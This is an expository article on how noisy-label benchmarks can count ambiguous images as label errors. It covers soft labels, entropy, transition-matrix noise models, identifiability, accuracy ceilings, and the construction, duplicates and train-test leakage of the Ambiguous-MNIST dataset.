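# Ambiguous images and wrong labels: how noisy-label benchmarks can mistake one for the other

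## Ambiguous images, wrong labels and what counts as ground truth

Image classification is the task of sorting pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Researchers usually train a classifier on a dataset that gives one class, or label, for each picture. They then test it on new pictures and count how often its answers match the recorded labels. Some labels are wrong because people click the wrong button, hurry, or know too little about the subject, or because automatic labelling software makes mistakes. Researchers who study learning with noisy labels try to find the wrong labels, or to train accurate classifiers in spite of them. They usually count a label as wrong if it differs from the reference label, the one class that a benchmark (a dataset with a fixed scoring rule) treats as the truth for an image.

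That definition fits some images better than others. For example, a dataset may label a clear handwritten 7 as a 2. A hastily written digit may have a loop that almost closes at the top, so that it could be a 4 or a 9. A photograph may show a dog and a cat on the same sofa, in a dataset that allows only one class per photograph.

The 2 is a corrupted label, meaning a recorded class that the image does not support. A slip may have produced it, or a faulty process, or a researcher who flipped labels on purpose for an experiment. The hasty digit and the photograph are ambiguous images, meaning that a careful, informed annotator (a person who assigns labels) could give each more than one class. The digit is a single object, but the viewer cannot tell which class it belongs to. The photograph clearly shows two animals, but the annotator has to name only one class. Either reading of the digit and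 either animal in the photograph is a defensible label, meaning a class that the image supports, whether or not it is the reference label.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, separate ambiguity in the observation from ambiguity in the question. Observations become ambiguous when information goes missing. If part of a handwritten 41 is covered, the rest may be a 41 or an 11. When a photograph of a ship is shrunk to a thumbnail, people start to disagree about what it shows, though they would probably have had no trouble with the ship itself. Handwriting is a partial exception, since some people's 1s and 7s are hard to tell apart even on the original paper. The textbook's example of ambiguity in the question is a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of web images whose best-known version has 1,000 classes. The reference label is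 "desk", but the desk holds a monitor and a coffee mug, which are also in the class list.

A class list can also make the label for a single object ambiguous. Gala points out in *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision* that ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "missile" and "projectile, missile". A more careful annotator or a better camera would not settle which class is correct.

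### Hard labels, soft labels and entropy

A hard label is a single class recorded for an image. A soft label gives each class a probability that reflects how strongly the image supports it. In a three-class example from *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025), a hard label might be [1, 0, 0] and a soft label [0.6, 0.2, 0.2].

Entropy condenses a soft label into one number for how ambiguous the image is. For probabilities p₁ to p_K over K classes, the formula is

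H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_K log₂ p_K),

with the result in bits and any class of zero probability adding nothing. Suppose the hasty digit supports 4 with probability 0.7 and 9 with probability 0.3. The 4 contributes 0.7 × 0.515 = 0.36 and the 9 contributes 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.52, so the entropy is 0.88 bits. An even split between two digits gives 1 bit, a clear 7 gives 0, and a scrawl that could equally be any of the ten digits gives 3.32. (Papers that use the natural logarithm report nats instead of bits, and 0.88 bits is 0.61 nats.)

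Low entropy doesn't show that an image's recorded label is right. The clear 7 has an entropy of 0 whether the dataset records it as a 7 or a 2. Entropy also doesn't distinguish an image that shows two classes from one that could be either. If the soft label for the dog-and-cat photograph splits evenly, its entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a blurred picture of one animal that might be a dog or a cat. A soft label can't represent "both" because its probabilities must add up to one. An answer set, the set of classes accepted as correct for an image, can include both classes, so the photograph's would be {dog, cat}.

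Researchers commonly estimate a soft label's probabilities by asking several people to label the image and taking the share who chose each class. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) estimate what they call the annotator distribution this way in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. But some votes are mistakes. If one annotator in ten hits the wrong key on a clear 7, the estimated soft label becomes 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy rises from 0 to 0.47 bits, though the image hasn't changed. Gruber and colleagues criticise much of the work on soft labels for tending to treat all variation between annotators as meaningful, when any set of votes may mix real differences in how people read the image with error.

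### Models of label noise

Researchers who design methods for handling wrong labels need a model of how the errors arise. Most models start from a transition matrix, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that an image with true class i has label j in the dataset.

Under symmetric noise, a label flips to another class chosen uniformly at random, regardless of the image. With a noise rate ε and K classes, each diagonal entry of the matrix is 1 − ε and every other entry is ε/(K − 1). In Gala's example with five classes and a noise rate of 20%, each label stays correct with probability 0.8 and moves to each of the other four classes with probability 0.05. Under class-conditional noise, the error probabilities can differ from row to row. In Gala's example of this, 40% of docks are labelled "rock", while every rock keeps its label. Under instance-dependent noise, the probability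 of an error depends on the individual image as well as its class, so each image in effect has its own matrix.

Under symmetric noise, a handwritten 4 is as likely to be mislabelled 0 as 9. Class-conditional noise can make 9 the more common error, but it gives a neat 4 and a sloppy 4 the same chance of being mislabelled. Only instance-dependent noise can make the sloppy 4 more likely to be mislabelled, and Gala describes real labelling errors as following this more complex pattern. All of these models assume that each image has a true class, which selects the row of the matrix, so there is no obvious row to use for a photograph of a dog and a cat.

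This literature also often uses two terms from research on how confident a classifier should be. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty in the data. The input itself allows more than one answer, so the soft label has an entropy above zero. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty in the model, which has not learned enough. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates the epistemic kind with a training set of 100 dogs and a single cat. The resulting model fails on many cats, and more pictures of cats would help. Extra data does not help in the same way when the uncertainty is aleatoric. If a scrawl could be a 4 or a 9, for example, seeing more of other people's handwriting would not help anyone decide which it is.

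According to Gala, aleatoric uncertainty, which textbooks often describe as irreducible, is irreducible only while the way of producing the data stays fixed; a sharper sensor, an extra source of information or a more meticulous annotator can all reduce it. The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty has a more serious limitation for telling ambiguity from error. Valdenegro-Toro classes both annotator disagreement and incorrect labels as data (aleatoric) uncertainty, so a high aleatoric estimate may reflect either an ambiguous image or a badly run labelling process.

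### Where the truth comes from

An image can have several defensible labels and still have one ground truth, if that truth comes from information outside the image. A hastily written digit may look like both a 4 and a 9, but the person who wrote it meant one of them. A blurred photograph may have a sharp original that shows the correct label.

The digits in MNIST, probably the best-known image benchmark, have such an outside source. They come from forms on which each writer had to write 130 digits, 13 of each, according to Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*. Wagstaff shows a digit from the collection that could be a 9 or a 5. It stays unclear beside digits by randomly chosen writers, but looks much less like a 9 beside a 9 in the same person's hand. The recorded label is 5. Knowing the handwriting gives a reader information that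 the image alone lacks. However, the labels may not all record what the writer meant. NIST, the US standards agency that published the collection, describes the classifications as "hand checked", so someone else's reading may also have influenced them.

Ground truth is clearer for images taken from video, because it is the event the video shows. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022) built SQUID-E, a dataset of 12,000 images from online videos of 20 kinds of event, such as weddings, birthday parties and medical procedures. They checked the videos by hand and took six frames from each. For 1,800 of the frames, covering six kinds of event, they also asked people to rate from 0% to 100% how likely it was that the frame came from a video of a given event. A rating of 100% meant the frame's contents could belong only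 to that event, and 50% meant the frame was as likely as not to come from it.

SQUID-E separately records what was happening and how much of it a viewer could tell from one frame. Someone who sees cake and balloons and answers "birthday party" has given a defensible label, even if the video turns out to show a wedding. A label can also be true without any visual support, as "wedding" is for a completely black frame from a wedding video. When Sanders and colleagues screened their annotators, they treated a rating above 5% for a completely black frame as a sign of poor work. A dataset that records only one class per image cannot show both whether a label is true and whether the image supports it.

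Researchers can also establish ground truth by making the images themselves, so that they know what went into each one. They can generate digits that sit between two classes, as in Ambiguous-MNIST, or paste part of one photograph into another, as in CutMix.

Most photographs come with no such record, and the usual substitute is the majority label, the class chosen by most of the people who labelled the image. This can hide ambiguity, as in Tao and colleagues' example of a low-resolution picture on which human votes spread over cat, dog and bird. They also construct an artificial dataset containing a cluster of points for which the correct soft label is 0.7 for one class and 0.3 for another. The majority label is the same for every point in the cluster, so the data look unambiguous. If a single annotator labelled each point according to those probabilities, about 30% of the labels would differ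 from the majority label, and a benchmark would report them as errors even though the annotator had made no mistakes.

The majority label also depends on how many people vote. If three people independently label the hastily written digit, each with a 30% chance of answering 9, then 9 wins the vote about 22% of the time. The majority label is evidence of how people read an image, but it may not match the digit the writer meant, and a different panel might have chosen another label.

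Some images have no single correct label, even with information from outside the image. The dog-and-cat photograph is one, unless the instructions supply a rule such as "name the largest animal". Tasks that call for personal judgment also produce such cases. Barbara Plank, who studies natural language processing, coined the term "human label variation" in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) for disagreement that comes from genuine differences of opinion, subjectivity, or there being two or more plausible views. Most of the discussion since then has concerned text. Gruber and colleagues expect less of this variation when people tell cats from dogs, because those categories exist independently of the annotator, than in tasks such as outlining structures in medical images.

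### When every departure counts as noise

The standard definition of label noise does not account for this ambiguity. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026), a statistics paper, defines it as "discrepancies between observed labels and the (unobserved) ground truth". This works when the ground truth is a fact about the world, such as the event in a video, but when the "truth" is a majority vote, or one annotator's choice between a desk and a coffee mug, the definition counts other defensible answers as errors. Noisy-label methods make the same assumption. *Representing and Detecting Label Ambiguity in IMU-Based Exercise Evaluation* (2026), a study of exercise ratings from wearable motion sensors, notes that these methods treat recorded annotations as corrupted versions of one true label and try to recover it, so the ambiguity is lost.

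Scoring works the same way. Gala gives the example of an image labeled "lion" and two models that each assign "lion" a probability of 0.2. One gives the remaining 0.8 to "cat" and the other gives it to "apple". Both receive the same penalty because the usual training loss depends only on the probability of the recorded class. Likewise, if a photograph labeled "desk" also plainly shows a coffee mug, a model that gives the remaining 0.8 to "coffee mug" receives the same penalty as one that gives it to "apple".

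The definition of a labelling error can determine whether ambiguous items appear more or less error-prone than others. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) showed this in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, using 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other and had written down their reasons. Two months later, the same four people reviewed all the labels and reasons without knowing who had written which. When Chew and colleagues counted a label as an error if it departed from the consensus, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error of other items. When they counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, ambiguous items had 0.68 times the odds of error of other items.

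The ninefold figure needs some care, because the researchers used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous items, and items on which people disagree are bound to have some labels that differ from the consensus. There were also only four annotators. Chew and colleagues suggest that a single shared truth may be a reasonable assumption for recognising objects or digits. But the change of direction is hard to dismiss, because people mostly stood by the labels that would have counted as mistakes under the consensus.

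Not every disputed label is defensible. Gala describes a range that runs from labels everyone would agree with, through labels that are one of several valid interpretations and labels that are wrong but unsurprising, to labels that are unacceptably wrong. Somebody has to decide where on that range to stop accepting labels. One option is to set a minimum probability for a class to count as defensible. At 0.1, both readings of the hasty digit pass, but at 0.4 the 9 becomes an error. Nothing in the image favours one threshold over the other. A class with one vote in twenty is even harder to judge, since the vote could be a mistake or an unusual but sound reading.

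Prior beliefs about the task do not provide an independent check either. Gruber and colleagues point to circular reasoning in which people take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then use that assumption to decide how much of the disagreement is legitimate.

The alternative to a threshold is to ask people to review the labels, as in the sentence study, but reviewers differ too. Chew and colleagues found that whether a label was judged defensible depended far more on which of the four people reviewed it than on which of them wrote it (a variance of 1.16 against 0.02, on the log-odds scale of their statistical model).

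## Theory: what a single recorded label can and cannot reveal

Reviewers can re-examine an image and debate its label, but most training sets include only one recorded class per image and no such review. A method that looks for errors has to start from those recorded classes. A simple model of how they arise shows the limits of what the method can infer.

### A two-step model of the recorded label

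In the first step, an annotator settles on one of the classes that the image supports. The model represents this choice as a random draw from the image's soft label, written s(x) for an image x. In the second step, the drawn class passes through a transition matrix T, which usually leaves it alone and sometimes changes it to another class. If T_ij is the probability that a drawn class i enters the dataset as class j, then the dataset records class j with probability

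q_j(x) = s_1(x)T_1j + s_2(x)T_2j + … + s_K(x)T_Kj,

or, in matrix form, q(x) = Tᵀs(x). Ambiguity enters in the first step, through a soft label that spreads over several classes. Corruption enters in the second, through the entries of T off the diagonal. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, use the same equation and let T vary from image to image, which makes the noise instance-dependent.

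The recorded distribution q(x) gives how often each label would appear if the same process labelled the image repeatedly. A dataset with one hard label per image contains only a single draw from q(x) for each image. Researchers can estimate q(x) by training a model on many images, but even knowing it exactly would not let them separate ambiguity in the image from errors in labelling.

### Two explanations for the same labels

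Suppose a digit supports 4 with probability 0.6 and 9 with probability 0.4, and annotators make no mistakes. T is then the identity matrix, so q(x) equals s(x), and the recorded label is 9 with probability 0.4. Now suppose another digit is plainly a 4, but a faulty process records 40% of such digits as 9s. Its soft label assigns probability 1 to 4, and the row of T for 4 has 0.6 under 4 and 0.4 under 9, so the recorded label is again 9 with probability 0.4. A recorded 9 is equally likely for both digits, although it is defensible for the first and corrupted for the second.

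Different mixtures of ambiguity and label error can also produce the same recorded labels. In an example from *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022), an image certainly belongs to one class and its label flips 30% of the time, so 70% of its labels name that class. An image with a 70/30 soft label gives the same 70% if 10% of first-class labels flip to the second class and 23.3% of second-class labels flip to the first, since 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.233 = 0.7. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) gives a three-class case in which two explanations fit the same recorded distribution, one with a probability of 0.59 for the middle class and the other with 0.70. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable because different settings produce exactly the same distribution of data, so collecting more data of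 the same kind can't show which setting is correct.

Using the same T for every image does not solve the problem. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* proves this for two classes by mixing a little of one class's images into the other's and adjusting the noise rates so that the recorded data stay the same. Suppose the recorded share of class A runs from 10% on the least A-like images in a dataset to 90% on the most A-like. At least two explanations fit every image. A tenth of labels could flip in each direction, with the images at both ends perfectly clear, or no labels could flip, with even the clearest images split 90/10 between the classes.

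The usual definition of label noise, which *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) also uses, assumes that all of s(x) is on a single class, so any spread in q(x) has to come from T. It therefore treats the 60/40 digit as a clear 4 with a 40% error rate.

### Ten thousand labels, counted in two ways

How much this matters depends on how many images are ambiguous. In a dataset of 10,000 images and ten classes, for example, 9,000 images might be clear and the other 1,000 might each have a soft label split 60/40 between two classes. The reference label is the more probable class. Annotators draw a class from each soft label, and then 5% of the labels flip to one of the other nine classes, chosen uniformly.

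Among the 9,000 clear images, 450 labels flip, and all of them land on a class that the image doesn't support.

For the 1,000 ambiguous images, the annotators choose the reference class 600 times and the second class 400 times. Of the 600 reference-class labels, 30 flip. On average, 3.3 of those (one ninth) land on the second class, which the image also supports, and 26.7 land on unsupported classes. Of the 400 labels for the second class, 20 flip. About 2.2 of those land on the reference class and 17.8 land on unsupported classes.

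| Images | Recorded as the reference class | Recorded as the other supported class | Recorded as an unsupported class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 clear | 8,550 | none | 450 |
| 600 ambiguous, reference class drawn | 570 | 3.3 | 26.7 |
| 400 ambiguous, second class drawn | 2.2 | 380 | 17.8 |
| All 10,000 | 9,122.2 | 383.3 | 494.4 |

In total, 877.8 labels (8.8% of the dataset) differ from the reference, but only 494.4 (4.9%) are indefensible. The second figure is slightly under 5% because a few flips land on a class that the image supports. A benchmark that counts every difference from the reference as an error would therefore report 8.8% noise, even though 44% of those labels are defensible. A detector that flagged exactly the indefensible labels would appear to miss that 44%.

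The ambiguous images make up a tenth of the dataset and account for 49% of the apparent errors, but only 9% of the indefensible labels. With 3,000 ambiguous images instead of 1,000, the apparent noise rate would rise to 16.3%, while the share of indefensible labels would fall slightly, to 4.8%.

### Known noise rates and anchor points

A researcher who knows T can recover s(x) from q(x) if T has an inverse. In the example, the uniform flips turn a soft-label probability s into a recorded probability of 0.0056 + 0.944s. The 0.6 becomes 0.572, and solving for s gives 0.6 again.

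Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, use the two-class version to check whether a model's predicted probabilities match how often the positive class is present. If annotators label a fraction a of true negatives and a fraction b of true positives as positive, the true share of positives is (recorded share − a)/(b − a). With a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and 74% of labels positive, the true share is 80%. Hanada and Futami apply this formula to groups of examples with similar model scores, because a single example has too few labels to give a recorded share. They also assume that, within each true class, the error rates don't change with the score. That assumption is probably less accurate for ambiguous images, because annotators are likely to make more mistakes on images with middling scores.

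T is usually unknown, and the most common way to estimate it relies on anchor points, which are examples that belong to one class with certainty. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. An anchor point's soft label has a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, so q(x) is the matching row of T. If labellers record an unmistakable 4 as a 9 in 3% of cases, the entry of T for 4s recorded as 9s is 0.03. The standard procedure trains a model to estimate q(x), finds the image with the highest estimated probability for each class, and uses that image's estimated distribution as the class's row of T.

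Scattered ambiguity does little harm to this procedure, because each class in the 10,000-image example can still have hundreds of clear members. The procedure goes wrong when a class has no clear members. Even a perfect photograph of a pair of sunglasses fits both of ImageNet's classes "sunglass" and "sunglasses", so neither class has an obvious anchor point. If the clearest image in each of two classes were 90/10 and nobody made any mistakes, the procedure would still estimate that 10% of labels flip in each direction. Correcting for those nonexistent flips would turn the 90/10 images into 100/0 and a 60/40 image into 62.5/37.5, removing real ambiguity and making the soft labels too confident.

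de Juan and colleagues propose a sturdier estimator, which selects a group of images for each class instead of relying on one, and they prove a limit on its error. Part of that limit depends on how many of the selected images truly belong to another class. Choosing a smaller, purer group reduces this part, but if no image belongs to the class with certainty, some of it remains however large the dataset. The limit also multiplies this impurity by a factor that grows with the noise. The factor is about 2.1 for the 5% uniform flips above, and 10 for two classes with 40% of labels flipping each way.

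*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* replaces anchor points with the assumption that the log-odds between classes are a linear function of chosen image features. If those features don't duplicate one another, the noise rates and soft labels are uniquely determined. Roughly speaking, a curve of this shape keeps heading towards 0 and 1, so if the recorded shares level off at 10% and 90%, the method attributes the plateaus to flipped labels. This could be wrong for the two sunglasses classes, where the plateaus could come from ambiguous images instead.

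Both approaches also need T to be the same for all images of a class. Under instance-dependent noise, the rate at which annotators mislabel neat 4s may be a poor estimate of how often they mislabel sloppy ones.

### Several labels for the same image

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) note in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* that one label per image isn't enough to identify T if T can differ freely between images. Liu and colleagues prove that three labels per image are enough, and two are not, if the labels come from the same matrix T(x) and are independent given the image and its true class. T(x) must also have full rank, which means that no row is a linear combination of the others. Nguyen and colleagues drop the rank condition and need 2C − 1 labels per image for C classes, which is three for two classes, 19 for ten and 1,999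 for a thousand.

A related result from crowdsourcing research applies when each annotator has their own confusion matrix, which is the same for every image. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) reports that this model is identifiable if three annotators with invertible matrices label enough of the same items. For two-class problems, Hanada and Futami show that two annotators can be enough if the examples also fall into two groups with different proportions of positives.

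These results all assume that an image has one hidden class, which every annotator tries to report. This is a poor description of ambiguity. Suppose three annotators label the 60/40 digit and make no mistakes. If they all report the same hidden class, perhaps because they know who wrote the digit, they always agree. If each reads the digit independently, their labels are three separate draws from q(x), and all three agree only 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³).

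A clear 4 whose labels are flipped independently 40% of the time also produces separate draws from the same q(x). The votes for the two images therefore have the same distribution, however many are collected. More votes improve the estimate of q(x) but don't show which step of the model caused the spread. Software that assumes an image's votes share one hidden class would fit the ambiguous digit as a 4 with a 40% error rate.

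Chew and colleagues divide labelling error into three parts: one due to the item, one due to lasting differences between annotators, and one that varies from one occasion to the next for the same annotator. Only asking the same annotator more than once can reveal the last part. Someone who labels a digit 9 every time probably believes it is a 9, while someone who answers 4 nine times and 9 once probably gave the 9 by mistake. But a person who is torn between two labels may also switch answers, and a person who lacks the necessary knowledge can make the same mistake every time.

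### Borrowing labels from similar images

Nineteen labels per image would be expensive, so researchers often use the labels of similar images instead. Nguyen and colleagues generate extra labels for an image from its nearest neighbours. Liu and colleagues show that an image and its two nearest neighbours can supply the three labels their theorem needs, if all three images have the same true class and the same T. In earlier measurements they cite, over 99% of images met the same-class condition when similarity was measured using a model trained on clean labels. When the model was trained on noisy labels, the figure was mostly around 80% or more.

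Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the condition looks strange for images with spread-out soft labels. For three neighbouring 60/40 digits whose classes are drawn independently, the chance that all three match is again 28%. Neighbours of an ambiguous digit are likely to be ambiguous in the same way, so averaging their labels gives a good estimate of the 60/40 split but doesn't show what caused it.

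Other work limits how T can vary between images:

- Cheng and colleagues assume that the closer two images are, the more similar their matrices should be.
- *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists earlier methods that assume a cap on the noise rate, build T(x) from separate parts of the image, or require extra information about T(x).
- Liu and colleagues prove that one label per image is enough within a known group of images that share a matrix, if the images have at least as many informative features as there are classes and the features are independent given the class. If the groups are unknown, the required number of features rises to 2GK − 1 for G groups and K classes, or 79 for four groups and ten classes.
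- *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) divides an image into a part that determines its class and a part that contributes to labelling errors. A causal version of T(x) is identifiable if a method can recover the second part.

Better features help in practice. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Liu and colleagues estimated T under 40% instance-dependent noise. The average error per entry was 8.4 percentage points with features learned from the noisy labels and 2.5 with features trained to be independent of one another. But they had added the noise themselves to a dataset of mostly clear pictures. When images are truly ambiguous, the same features may both determine the class and cause labeling errors. For example, the nearly closed loop on a sloppy 4 makes 9 a reasonable reading, but it also makes a careless annotator more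 likely to label it 9 by mistake.

### Checking against an outside truth

Researchers can avoid most of these assumptions by checking some of the labels directly. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) describes a method in which adjudicators decide the correct label for a random subset of items. An item's chance of selection can be higher if annotators disagreed on it, but the chance must be known and must stay above zero even if they agreed. The method does not assume that annotators are unbiased or that they make mistakes independently.

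The scheme assumes that the adjudicated label is correct, where "correct" means the label the chosen procedure would assign. If the procedure allows only one class per image, adjudicators will mark the second reading of a 60/40 digit as wrong, just as the benchmark did. They need to record an answer set instead. In the 10,000-image example, reviewing 1,000 randomly chosen images with answer sets would typically estimate the share of indefensible labels to within about 1.3 percentage points of the true 4.9%.

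### The accuracy ceiling

Training a good classifier requires less than finding the errors does. Uniform flips reduce the probabilities of the 60/40 image to 0.572 and 0.383, but the same class remains the most likely. Oyen and colleagues calculate that with ten classes this holds until 90% of labels are wrong, although flips that always go to one particular class can make a classifier fail at 50%. Flips that depend on the image can harm a classifier at much lower rates. *Label Noise* (2024) shows more generally that, under instance-dependent noise, training as if there were no noise comes close to the best worst-case guarantee any method can offer.

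Ambiguity still limits the score of even an ideal classifier. Suppose the label of each test image is a fresh draw from q(x). A classifier that answers class k is then marked correct with probability q_k(x), so its best choice is the most probable class. The highest expected accuracy is the average of that class's probability over all test images. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) gives the same result as the lowest possible error on an image, which is one minus its largest class probability.

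With 9,000 clear images, 1,000 ambiguous ones split 60/40 and no flips, the ceiling is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 96%. Chance could move an ideal classifier's score on a single test set of this size by about 0.3 points either way. Adding the 5% flips lowers the ceiling to 91.2%, the share of labels in the table that match the reference. The ceiling applies to classifiers that use only the image. A classifier that also used the writer's other digits, as in Wagstaff's example, might do better.

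Without the flips, a classifier that always chose the less probable reading of the ambiguous images would score 94%, and one that chose between the readings at random in 60/40 proportion would score 95.2%. Both would give only defensible answers. With majority labels for the test set, an ideal classifier can score 100%, but the one that always chooses the less probable reading drops to 90%.

### Flipped labels as a stand-in for ambiguity

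Noisy-label benchmarks can count ambiguity as error, while research on uncertainty often does the reverse and uses wrong labels to represent ambiguity. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods that report aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately actually keep them apart. To raise aleatoric uncertainty, they randomly swapped the labels of 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of ten percentage points. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) likewise replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels at random in CIFAR-10 and in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and averaged the resulting uncertainty over a clean test set.

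Swapping labels is a good choice because it leaves the images unchanged, whereas blurring the images could also make them unfamiliar to the model and so raise epistemic uncertainty. And because a model trained on hard labels learns only from q(x), a flipped label can have the same effect on it as a second reading of the image.

Uniform flips produce a different q(x) from most real ambiguity. A clear image whose label flips 40% of the time has a probability of 0.6 for its own class and 0.044 for each of the other nine, which gives an entropy of 2.24 bits. An ambiguous digit split 60/40 between two classes has the same top probability but an entropy of only 0.97 bits, because all the remaining probability falls on one alternative. Uniform flips also affect every image equally, whereas only some images are ambiguous. A method that assigned every image the same aleatoric uncertainty, and raised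 it as the noise rate rose, would do well on a test of averages even though it couldn't pick out a single ambiguous image.

In experiments by de Jong and colleagues, aleatoric estimates closely followed the injected noise. On CIFAR-10, the estimates also tended to rise with more training data, which should not have made the pictures more ambiguous.

The two problems also need different remedies. de Jong and colleagues suggest taking a new picture when aleatoric uncertainty is high, which makes sense when the object is hidden. A new picture would not help with a clear photograph of a ship labeled "frog", which needs the right label. They acknowledge that their test applies to whole datasets and does not show whether the estimates are right for individual examples. They write that testing this would require experiments that control the true uncertainty of each example.

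## Generated digits with more than one reading: Ambiguous-MNIST and AmbiGuess

Researchers can control the uncertainty of each example, as de Jong and colleagues suggest, by generating the images themselves. Ordinary test sets contain few ambiguous images. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) examined the 300 MNIST test digits on which a classifier was least certain and found only 18 that might be ambiguous. The others were clear digits that the classifier handled badly or images that weren't valid digits.

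Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues had already built Ambiguous-MNIST, a set of deliberately unclear digits, in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021). They used a neural network to draw shapes that fall between ordinary digits, so that they could test methods of estimating uncertainty on images with more than one reading.

### Building Ambiguous-MNIST

The images come from a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses each MNIST digit into a latent code, a list of 32 numbers, and the decoder turns the code back into a picture. Training also pushes the codes into one continuous cloud, so a point between two codes often decodes to something that looks like handwriting. Averaging the codes of a 4 and a 9 can give a single digit with a loop that almost closes, whereas averaging their pixels would show one digit faintly on top of the other.

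Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues published their code as a notebook. The code picks random MNIST digits from different classes, encodes them, takes a randomly weighted average of the encodings, and decodes the result. The paper describes mixing two digits at a time, but the code mixes two, three or four.

Many of the decoded images are junk or perfectly clear. To find the useful ones, the code runs each image through an ensemble, here five small classifiers of a type called LeNet that the researchers trained separately on MNIST. The last layer of each classifier, the softmax, converts its scores into probabilities for the ten digits. The code then calculates the mutual information, which measures how much the classifiers disagree with one another:

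mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

If all five classifiers give probabilities of 0.5 to 4 and 0.5 to 9, the average prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the mutual information is 0. If three classifiers are certain of a 4 and two are certain of a 9, the average prediction is 60/40 and has an entropy of 0.67 nats. Each individual prediction has an entropy of 0, so the mutual information is 0.67 nats. Agreement on a 50/50 split suggests a digit halfway between 4 and 9, while confident disagreement suggests an image unlike those the classifiers were trained on. The code discards images with a mutual information above 0.05 nats or an entropy below 0.05 nats (roughly a 99/1 split), and continues until it has about 4.2 million candidates.

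Most candidates are barely ambiguous. Nearly a million have an entropy between 0.05 and 0.078 nats, and only 26 have one between 1.4 and 1.6. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore divide the candidates into 50 entropy bands and draw from each separately. The number they draw grows with the fifth root of the band's size, so a band with 100,000 times as many candidates supplies only ten times as many images. Even so, slightly over half of the test images have an entropy below 0.44 nats (0.63 bits), about the entropy of an 84/16 split between two digits.

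Finally, the code draws ten labels for each image from the ensemble's average prediction. An image that the ensemble splits 70/30 between 4 and 9 would receive, on average, seven 4s and three 9s. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues also offer a version of the dataset with the average prediction itself as a soft label.

### Image counts and duplicates

The paper and the released files give different sizes for Ambiguous-MNIST and for Dirty-MNIST, which combines it with ordinary MNIST.

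| Dataset | Size in the paper | Entries in the download | Images in the download, without the repeats for extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous-MNIST, training | 60,000 | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST, test | 10,000 | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| Dirty-MNIST, training | 120,000 | 120,000 | 66,000 |
| Dirty-MNIST, test | 20,000 | 70,000 | 16,000 |

The training figures match if "60,000" counts image-label pairs. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues explain in *DDU's Dirty-MNIST*, the guide to the download, that 6,000 images have ten labels each and that the files list every image ten times, once per label. The test files follow the same pattern, so they have six times as many entries as the paper reports. By default, the software adds a little random noise to every entry so that a method can't detect the copies and discard them. Mukhoti and colleagues advise keeping each group of ten together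 when splitting the data. Otherwise the same digit can end up on both sides.

The 12,000 images also include unintended duplicates. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) removed 1,392 exact duplicates, which left 10,608 images. They also found leakage, with some images in both the training and the test set.

The notebook suggests how this happened. Within each band, the code chooses random entropy values and takes a candidate close to each, so it can pick the same candidate many times. It then splits the picks between the training and test sets. The roughly 156 test images with entropy above 1.4 nats all come from about 26 candidates, which also supply the training set. The leakage is therefore probably worst among the most ambiguous digits, and a model's score on those may partly reflect memorization.

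### Ambiguous digits and unfamiliar pictures

Dirty-MNIST tests whether a method can distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. A digit classifier should be uncertain about a shape between a 4 and a 9, and also about a photograph of a shoe. A useful system would report both readings of the digit and give no answer for the shoe.

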